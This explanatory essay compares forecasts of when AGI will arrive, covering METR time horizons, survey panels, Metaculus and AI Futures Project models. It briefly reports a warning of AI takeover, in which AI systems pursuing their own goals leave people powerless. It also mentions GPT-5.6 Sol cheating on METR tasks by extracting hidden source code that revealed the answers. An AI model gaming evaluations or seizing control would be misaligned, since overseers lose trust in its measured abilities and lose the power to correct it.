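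The best-known number in OpenAI's report is 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. It measures how long the agents ran, as Jungco (2026) explained in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. It therefore does not support the opening claim of Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, that agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day that human researchers worked. An agent-workday is eight hours, so 3.1 of them is 24.8 hours. A researcher who runs four agents for 6.2 hours each in a day reaches that total, even if all four produce something useless.

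The 3.1 figure also differs from the multiplier in *AI 2027*, which compares how much progress a company makes with and without AI. OpenAI's report doesn't include that comparison. OpenAI did report that its staff were running more experiments per person than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. But the company also had much more computing power than in 2025, so the agents may explain only part of the increase.

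The figure does show how quickly the staff's habits changed. Until June, agents ran for less time in total than people worked, but by the middle of August they ran for three times as long. Use also varied widely between researchers, which the average doesn't show. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, while the top tenth each used more than $7,000.

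Other parts of the report are better evidence about the intern. OpenAI found that agents' success rates rose between January and July on tasks of several lengths. However, it used an AI system to judge success and excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. If many of those were failures, the reported rates are too high. People also had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intern can need help, but the definition includes tasks that take a few days, and these would take a day at most.

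Attendance fell at the regular sessions that several teams held to help researchers fix technical problems, and one team stopped holding them. This is a small sign that the agents are useful, since staff would otherwise have little reason to stop asking colleagues for help.

On this evidence, it is plausible that OpenAI built what it had promised. An outsider cannot confirm it.

Success with the intern is weaker evidence that OpenAI will reach its next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Heaven he was aiming for "a whole research lab in a data center". A laboratory has to decide which questions are worth asking, and OpenAI's staff used agents least for this part of research. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI could reach the 2028 target if its agents learn to plan as quickly as they learned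 to write code, but the data from 2026 cannot show whether they will.

OpenAI also says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. So if it misses its published date of March 2028, the research may have been harder than expected, or the company may have chosen to slow down. Readers could not tell which from the date alone, so OpenAI would need to say in advance what would count as a deliberate delay.

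### A milestone that came early

Predictions about AI can also be too cautious. The only correct prediction on AI Forecast Ledger's list comes from a public bet between AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano about whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In early 2022, Christiano put the chance at 8%. Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher. In 2025, the last year the bet covered, Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for gold, and Yudkowsky won the bet.

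Christiano had helped to develop the method of training AI on human feedback, and he had looked at past Olympiad problems before making his forecast. Anyone relying on it would have considered gold by 2025 a remote possibility. A leading expert had therefore underestimated what AI would do in 2025, the same year for which Musk had overestimated it.

But one surprise does not show that Christiano is a bad forecaster, because events to which a good forecaster gives an 8% chance should happen about one time in twelve.

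### What it takes to measure a track record

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Each event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, and the score is the average squared difference between these values and the probabilities the forecaster gave. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. A forecaster who knows nothing about the events can always score 0.25 by answering 50% to each, so any score above 0.25 is worse than that.

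Suppose Clara and David forecast the same four events, of which two happen. All the numbers are invented:

| Event | Happened? | Clara's forecast | Clara's squared error | David's forecast | David's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| B | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| C | No | 90% | 0.81 | 30% | 0.09 |
| D | No | 90% | 0.81 | 20% | 0.04 |
| **Average** | | | **0.41** | | **0.095** |

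Clara predicted both A and B, and with more confidence than David. But she was just as confident about two events that never happened, and squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Her score is therefore much worse than his, and worse than 0.25.

On the Olympiad bet, Christiano's 8% forecast gives him a score of about 0.85, which is the square of 0.08 minus 1. Yudkowsky's score would be about 0.71 if he meant exactly 16%. Yudkowsky won the bet, but at 16% he too would have thought gold unlikely. AI Forecast Ledger lists the result as a hit for him, which makes it sound as if he had predicted it.

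A grader cannot score most of the company leaders' statements without inventing a probability. If Altman's "may" meant 30%, his prediction about agents gets a penalty of 0.09. If it meant 70%, the penalty is 0.49, more than five times as large. Musk's "probably" has the same problem.

Amodei did give Patel probabilities, but they will be of little use soon for judging his forecasting. His hunch that powerful AI would arrive within one to three years was an even chance, which by itself is uninformative because it gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. His 90% for the next ten years will score 0.01 if powerful AI arrives in that time and 0.81 if it does not (lower is better). Unless it arrives sooner, nobody will know the score until 2036.

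A few quotations are also a poor sample of what someone predicted. If 30 of an executive's 40 predictions come true, an admirer can accurately quote four successes and a critic four failures. AI Forecast Ledger says it records "the loudest public predictions", which are likely to be bolder than the rest. It also has only one settled prediction each for Amodei, Musk and Altman. All three depended on how fast AI improved in 2025, so they are not independent tests of AI forecasting.

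The sample is even more misleading because the predictions with the earliest dates are the first to fail. LeCun's view that human-level AI was about a decade away cannot be shown to be too early until the mid-2030s, and it can be shown to be too late only if such AI arrives before then. Until such AI arrives, a count of failed AGI dates will include only dates that were too early, however the later forecasts turn out.

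## What forecasters outside the companies expect

Too few of the company leaders' predictions have been settled to show how much to trust their AGI dates. Many people who do not run AI companies have also published dates. In 2026 the best-known of these dates ranged from 2027 to 2050, but the forecasters were often predicting different events.

### A panel with a median of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at frontier AI companies, so the panel is not wholly independent of the industry. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on many subjects. Some on the panel finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year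 of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and others did very well on a public forecasting website.

The panel answered questions about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and the results appeared in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). To count as AGI, a system had to be on sale and meet two requirements:

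- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median answer was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Asked when this would happen, assuming that it did, the experts gave a median of 2050 and the superforecasters 2047.

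The 2050 date therefore leaves out a 20% chance that the panel will not recognise AGI this century. Multiplying the experts' answers together gives their approximate overall chances:

| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Based on these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but the condition evidently makes the median look about seven years earlier.

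The demanding milestone probably matters more. It pushes the date later because AI must excel in every non-physical occupation, so the last one determines the date. Suppose AI outperformed the best professionals in all but one of these occupations by 2035, and in the last one by 2050. The answer to the institute's question would be 2050, but most of the workers would have faced competition from AI 15 years earlier.

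The panel must also agree that AGI has arrived, which could take years if its members argue about the definition as people did over Astra. Readers criticised the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* for presenting an earlier question in a way that confused what panellists would later say with what would actually happen, and the institute revised the report. The institute's June 2026 article explains the wording properly, but a heading still says that experts' median forecast is for AGI to "occur by 2050", without mentioning the condition or the need for agreement.

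The same panel expected AI to improve much faster at software. The institute asked about AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The median expert expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and superforecasters expected this by 2028. A typical expert therefore expected about 20 years between AI that can usually do a day's programming and AI that outperforms leading professionals in every office job.

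Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, a panel of 264 experts and superforecasters raised its estimate of AI's likely impact by 2040. On a ten-point scale of technological importance, the experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, close to electricity's level on the scale.

### Metaculus and its crowd

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast when an event will happen by assigning probabilities to different dates. The site combines these forecasts into a community forecast. About 1,800 people have answered its main AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020).

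The prediction market Manifold has a copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, with the same criteria. A single system must pass a two-hour conversation, using text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose it as a machine. It must also answer expert questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

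The robotics requirement is harder to meet than anything in the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone. The other requirements are easier than the institute's, because a system could pass every test and still do an accountant's work poorly, and it does not have to be for sale or affordable.

A copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) shows a median forecast of April 2030 in February 2025. By late October the median had moved to June 2033, with the middle half of forecasts between October 2028 and June 2045. The October figures come from the page of an easier question by a user called Anthony (2020). Longterm Wiki recorded September 2032 in March 2026, and on 4 September a reader commenting on AI Futures Project's website gave the date as February 2033.

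The Centre for Future Generations told policymakers that expert timelines had shortened dramatically. The Metaculus crowd's timeline instead lengthened by about three years during 2025 and then barely changed for most of 2026. The reason is unclear. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) points out that a crowd's forecast can change without anyone changing their mind if different people take part. Metaculus had about 1,500 forecasters on this question in February 2025 and 1,800 by October.

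Anthony's question is about when a "weakly general" system will arrive. Its tests are easier than the main question's and don't include robotics. In October 2025 its median forecast was August 2027, about six years earlier than the main question's. Both groups of forecasters used the same website in the same month, so the easier tests probably explain most of the difference.

### AI Futures Project's revisions

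AI Futures Project, the small group behind *AI 2027*, builds a mathematical model and then adjusts its results by judgement. It forecasts several milestones:

- Automated Coder is AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher is AI good enough that the company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
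- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group treats this as AGI.

In August 2026, AI Futures Project combined three ways of predicting the Automated Coder. One extrapolated time horizons, another used the revenue of the leading AI company, and the third used coding uplift, which means how many times faster AI makes software engineers. An uplift of 1 is no improvement, so the group tracked uplift minus 1 and assumed that it doubled at a steady rate:

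months until Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the current uplift is 2, that an Automated Coder requires an uplift of 20, and that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028. If the current uplift were only 1.2, the top of the range in one METR study, it would take 33 months. METR thought that study's figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The full model can give earlier dates because it also includes AI speeding up its own development.

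The forecasters' judgements can matter as much as the data. Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed about how long a task AI would have to complete, with an 80% success rate, before it could replace a company's programmers. Kokotajlo chose a task that takes a person one year, while Lifland chose one that takes 125 years. Switching from Kokotajlo's figure to Lifland's moves the forecast for such an AI, called the Automated Coder, from October 2028 to December 2029, Lifland wrote in AI Futures Project's comments.

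AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group now assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, after new AI models did better than the group had expected. By August, Kokotajlo's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was November 2028.

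The biggest recent change in forecasts came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

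Several simple extrapolations, using different measures, put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. But METR's report influenced the new forecasts most. It concerned one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The group's most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Such a surprising result could mean that the model was badly wrong, METR's estimate was too high, or both. The group published quickly because it considered the subject urgent, and warned that its modelling might contain errors.

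These forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although Lifland and colleagues want the companies to pause.

### All tasks or all occupations

Question wording has an even larger effect in a survey that the research project AI Impacts published in 2024. In autumn 2023, it asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

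When respondents were asked about occupations instead of tasks, the date for a 50% chance that machines could do them all was 2116, which was 69 years later than the date for tasks. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, because an occupation consists of tasks and machines that can do every task can do every occupation.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that some researchers may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even after AI could do every task better. They may also not have thought carefully. The first explanation is less convincing because AI Impacts had told participants to ignore any advantage of being human, such as being accepted on a jury, and to consider what was feasible rather than what employers would adopt.

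Even the 2047 estimate depends on how AI Impacts combined the answers. It asked half of the participants for the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the others for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. It then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* later pooled the questions about tasks and occupations, and estimated a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. It recommends reporting those two dates instead of a median, which is sensible because one change of wording can move the median by decades.

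AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years before the median forecast, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

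Newer surveys do not always give earlier dates. In 2023, AI Impacts' respondents predicted 2047 for every task, including physical ones, while in 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted 2050 for non-physical work alone. The two groups had different members, and the newer question required a product on sale, not just feasible technology.

### Warnings about takeover and superintelligence

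One of the most alarming statements of late 2026 was about an AI takeover rather than the arrival of AGI. Christiano gave that year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November, with Hinton as host (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures 2026*, 2026). He began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and that people would be powerless to stop them.

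Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He must therefore think there is at least a 10% chance that AI powerful enough to take over will exist within the year. If he thought such AI had a 50% chance of taking over, he would have to put the chance of its existing at 20%. But his figure cannot be turned into a median date for AGI, because a system might be able to seize control and still be worse than leading professionals in some occupations.

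Nichols (2026) reported in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* that Christiano expected AI to accelerate its own progress. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, so he was no longer a complete outsider. But he was not promoting the industry's plans, since he thought the companies should immediately stop working on better algorithms.

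According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, Hinton told the audience that superintelligence was closer than people had expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. That month, experts quoted by Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, said superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. "As soon as" gives the earliest date a speaker takes seriously, so someone whose median forecast is 2035 could also say it.

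### Comparing the same event

The forecasts look less contradictory once each date has its event and its conditions beside it:

| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Forecast | Made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | No major disruption to science | 50% by 2047 | 2023 |
| AI Impacts respondents | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | No major disruption to science | 50% by 2116 | 2023 |
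| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI, with no robotics | None | Median August 2027 | October 2025 |
| Institute's experts | Panel agrees that AI on sale outperforms leading professionals in every non-physical occupation | Happens before 2100 | Median 2050 | Spring 2026 |
| Institute's superforecasters | Same as above | Happens before 2100 | Median 2047 | Spring 2026 |
| Metaculus | One system passes conversation, knowledge, programming and robotics tests | None | Median February 2033 | September 2026 |
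| AI Futures Project | AI at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Christiano | AI takeover | None | About 10% in the next year | November 2026 |

The two closest definitions are the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI and AI Futures Project's Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Both concern mental work. AI Futures Project requires more skill, since AI must match top experts rather than outperform the 90th percentile. The institute also requires the system to be on sale, affordable and recognised by the panel. If those extra requirements took five years to meet, AI that matched top experts in 2028 would satisfy the institute's definition in 2033, but the institute's experts gave answers that imply only about a 20% chance of this by 2039.

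A deliberate slowdown could explain some of the remaining gap, because the panel had to allow for one and AI Futures Project did not. But the slowdown would have to be very long. AI Futures Project's own plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Even if governments adopted that plan and it worked, the delay would end ten years before the experts' median date for AGI.

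In August, before METR's report on Anthropic, Kokotajlo's median forecast was already November 2028, so the months between the forecasts are not the main reason for the gap either.

The groups disagree much less about the near future. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, the 80% horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to eight hours by early 2027. The institute's superforecasters expected it to reach eight hours in 2028, and its experts expected this in 2030. The gap is therefore one to three years for that milestone, compared with about 20 years for AGI. Most of the disagreement is about what happens after AI can do a day's programming, especially whether it will then speed up AI research enough to master other work quickly.

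### How much weight each group deserves

Superforecasters have the best general record, but they earned it mainly on geopolitical questions that were settled fairly soon. Most cannot test unreleased models or see inside the companies. They tend to expect gradual change, which usually makes their forecasts more accurate but can make them slow to accept an unusually fast trend. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. For example, superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July.

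AI experts did better in Todd's comparison but were still too cautious. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. Todd was also too cautious. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), another forecaster found that her January forecast for time horizons was clearly too low by early March.

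These errors are a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but not to replace them with the leaders' dates. Most of Todd's examples concern benchmark scores and revenue, which may rise long before AI outperforms professionals in every occupation. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

AI researchers understand the technology better than generalists do, but knowing how to improve an algorithm does not make someone good at predicting the progress of a whole field. Researchers with strong views about AGI may also be more willing to answer surveys, and people who expect AI to be important may be more likely to enter the field. The contradictory answers about tasks and occupations suggest that many respondents had no settled timeline.

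Metaculus is open to more kinds of people, but it gives them little reason to keep a distant forecast up to date. Its AGI question could stay unresolved for decades, and until then nobody would learn whose forecast was best. Prediction markets have a similar problem. Suppose a share that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2036 costs 50 cents, and a trader thinks it is worth 60 cents. The expected profit is 20% over ten years, or about 1.8% a year. A savings account might pay more, so the trader might not buy the share even though they think the price is too low. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question uses play money and appeared to have only 23 traders, so its expected date of 2036 is weak evidence.

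AI Futures Project publishes its assumptions and checks its old predictions, which makes its mistakes easier to find. In August it estimated that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. But its members share many assumptions, and they campaign for a slowdown that short timelines make more urgent. Their accuracy so far also covers only the early part of the scenario, in which people still do most AI research. The forecast for 2027 depends on what happens when AI takes over that research, and it is too early to judge whether they are right about that.

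## Whether measured progress supports a near date

Forecasters who expect AGI soon rely heavily on measurements of what AI can already do. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI's measured abilities are rising fast.
2. The tests stand for real work.
3. The rise will continue at its present speed or quicken.
4. Within a few years it will reach a level that counts as AGI.

The conclusion depends on all four. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's typical expert expects rapid progress in software but gives a median date of 2050 for AGI.

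### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's chart of time horizons is the best-known evidence that AI's abilities are rising fast. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity whose results a computer can check. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

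A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long AI can work alone, and agents usually finish several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length and doesn't apply to each one. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or a freelancer, because someone who already knew the project would need less time.

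The length of tasks that AI models can complete has grown quickly, and the growth has sped up. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. On 20 November 2026, METR published new results that added much longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

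The trend is more reliable than the estimated horizon of any one model. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had few tasks long enough to tell the newest models apart. In June, METR (2026) also warned that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

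The human completion times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in them could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

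Some doublings may also be easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it matters less for the recent growth because the leading models passed 30 minutes some time ago.

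### How far an extrapolated date moves

If the doubling time stays constant, the wait for a longer horizon is:

years to target = doubling time in years × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

If the current 50% horizon is one working week (40 hours) and the target is one working year (2,000 hours), the horizon has to become 50 times longer, which takes about 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 1.7 years, and the horizon would reach the target in July 2028. At the historical doubling time of 210 days, it would reach the target in February 2030.

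Requiring a higher success rate pushes the date back further. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion thread. Closing that 5.5-fold gap would take about two and a half more doublings. If the same curve holds at higher success rates, the 99% horizon is about 1/280 of the 50% horizon. A model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% success would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about nine minutes.

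The table counts from 20 November 2026 and assumes that today's models have a curve of the same shape as GPT-5's:

| Target task length | Success rate | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 210 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 50% | July 2027 | January 2028 |
| One working year | 50% | July 2028 | February 2030 |
| One working year | 80% | April 2029 | July 2031 |
| One working year | 99% | January 2031 | October 2034 |
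| 125 working years | 80% | May 2031 | July 2035 |

Lifland chose the last target as the threshold for replacing a company's programmers. The 99% row is the least certain because METR does not publish horizons at that level. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

All ten dates start from the same measurement, yet they span eight years. An error in that measurement would matter much less. If the true horizon today were 2.3 times shorter than a working week, each date in the faster column would be only about four months later. Most of the difference between the dates must therefore come from the choice of target and the future doubling time, and METR's chart cannot establish either.

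### Whether the tests stand for real work

In 2026, AI produced results in mathematics that would have been hard to believe two years earlier. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) that another internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, in December.

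Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could do its staff's work. The October round had 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Models had to find the relevant context and use tools, and Epoch AI judged the results by the standard it applies to people. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models had met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

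An AI system that scores 82% is like an employee who does four-fifths of a report and leaves a colleague to find and fix the rest. Still, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best score in October was 65%, so it rose by 17 points in about a month. But the test is small, and all its tasks come from one employer whose work is mostly research and writing.

Reinforcement learning plausibly explains the contrast with mathematics. A model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. This works well when a computer can check a proof or run a program within seconds, but it is much harder when nobody will know for a year whether a research direction was a good choice. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks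 and on open-ended ones.

METR's November results suggest that there is a gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anthropic found something similar when it asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for a coin toss. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compared research proposals written by AI with work that researchers went on to publish. The models matched the broad directions of each field but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

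Amodei told Patel that training on checkable tasks already improves performance on others. He compared this to the early history of language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of stories and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and began to do things nobody had trained it to do. Amodei expects the same to happen once companies train on a wide enough range of tasks. Patel asked why companies were then paying to teach models individual skills, such as using the messaging program Slack. Amodei answered that the aim is variety and that nobody intends to cover every skill.

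Anthropic's sales are some evidence for Amodei's prediction. He says the company's revenue rose from about $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. Customers would be unlikely to pay that much for a model that was good only at tests. But they may be paying for a tool that helps their staff, which could be worth that much without meeting Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

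*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) challenges METR's chart most directly. It compares the chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does the companies' own work. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's recent rate. If AI stays 18 months behind on real work, a date of 2028 becomes 2030. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart implies. If that continues, the gap will keep widening, and lawmakers will learn very little from the benchmark date about when AI can do most office work. The record covers only four months at one company, however, and Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from the models' scores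 on a general index. Staff may also have given their agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

### Whether the rise will continue

More computing power and better algorithms have driven most of the progress so far. According to Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5 times a year, down from roughly six times in 2023. Capacity to run AI agents grew faster, by an estimated 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, but Epoch AI expects that pace to slow.

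Better algorithms let a company get the same performance from less computing power. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers algorithms the larger source of recent progress. If he is right, slower growth in chip supply would not by itself end that progress. But researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so a shortage would eventually slow algorithmic progress too.

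The date would come much earlier than in the table only if each doubling took less time than the last. Suppose the next one takes 3.6 months and each later one is 10% shorter. A horizon of one working year then arrives in 16 months instead of 20. Any number of doublings would take less than 36 months in total, so even a horizon of 125,000 years would arrive before the end of 2029. Nobody should take the formula literally that far, but it shows why forecasters argue so much about whether the doubling time is shrinking.

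METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate is the main evidence of such a speed-up, but it is unusually hard for outsiders to assess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

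### How AI could speed up AI research, and what could stop it

AI speeds up research only if it helps with whatever is limiting the research. If a laboratory already has more good ideas than it can test, a model that generates a thousand more will make little difference.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much help AI must be giving if METR is right. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so doubling the overall rate means that algorithms must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally:

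rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the rate of progress then takes nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive, close to the twelvefold gain that staff informally report. She compared this to living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which helps more than having ten times as many colleagues.

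Her formula sets no limit on how much extra labour can speed up algorithmic progress. A hundredfold increase in labour would make algorithms improve ten times as fast, even with no extra chips. Someone who expects experiments to be a bottleneck would reject that. Suppose a researcher spends half of each project thinking and writing code, and the other half waiting for experiments. If AI makes the first half ten times faster, the project takes 55% as long, so it goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI makes the first half instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast.

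Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks Anthropic's progress already rules out the strictest versions of this objection, because the company has roughly doubled its speed without reaching such a limit. He still finds it plausible that computing power will become a bottleneck later. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger models, and researchers could not discover those without more chips.

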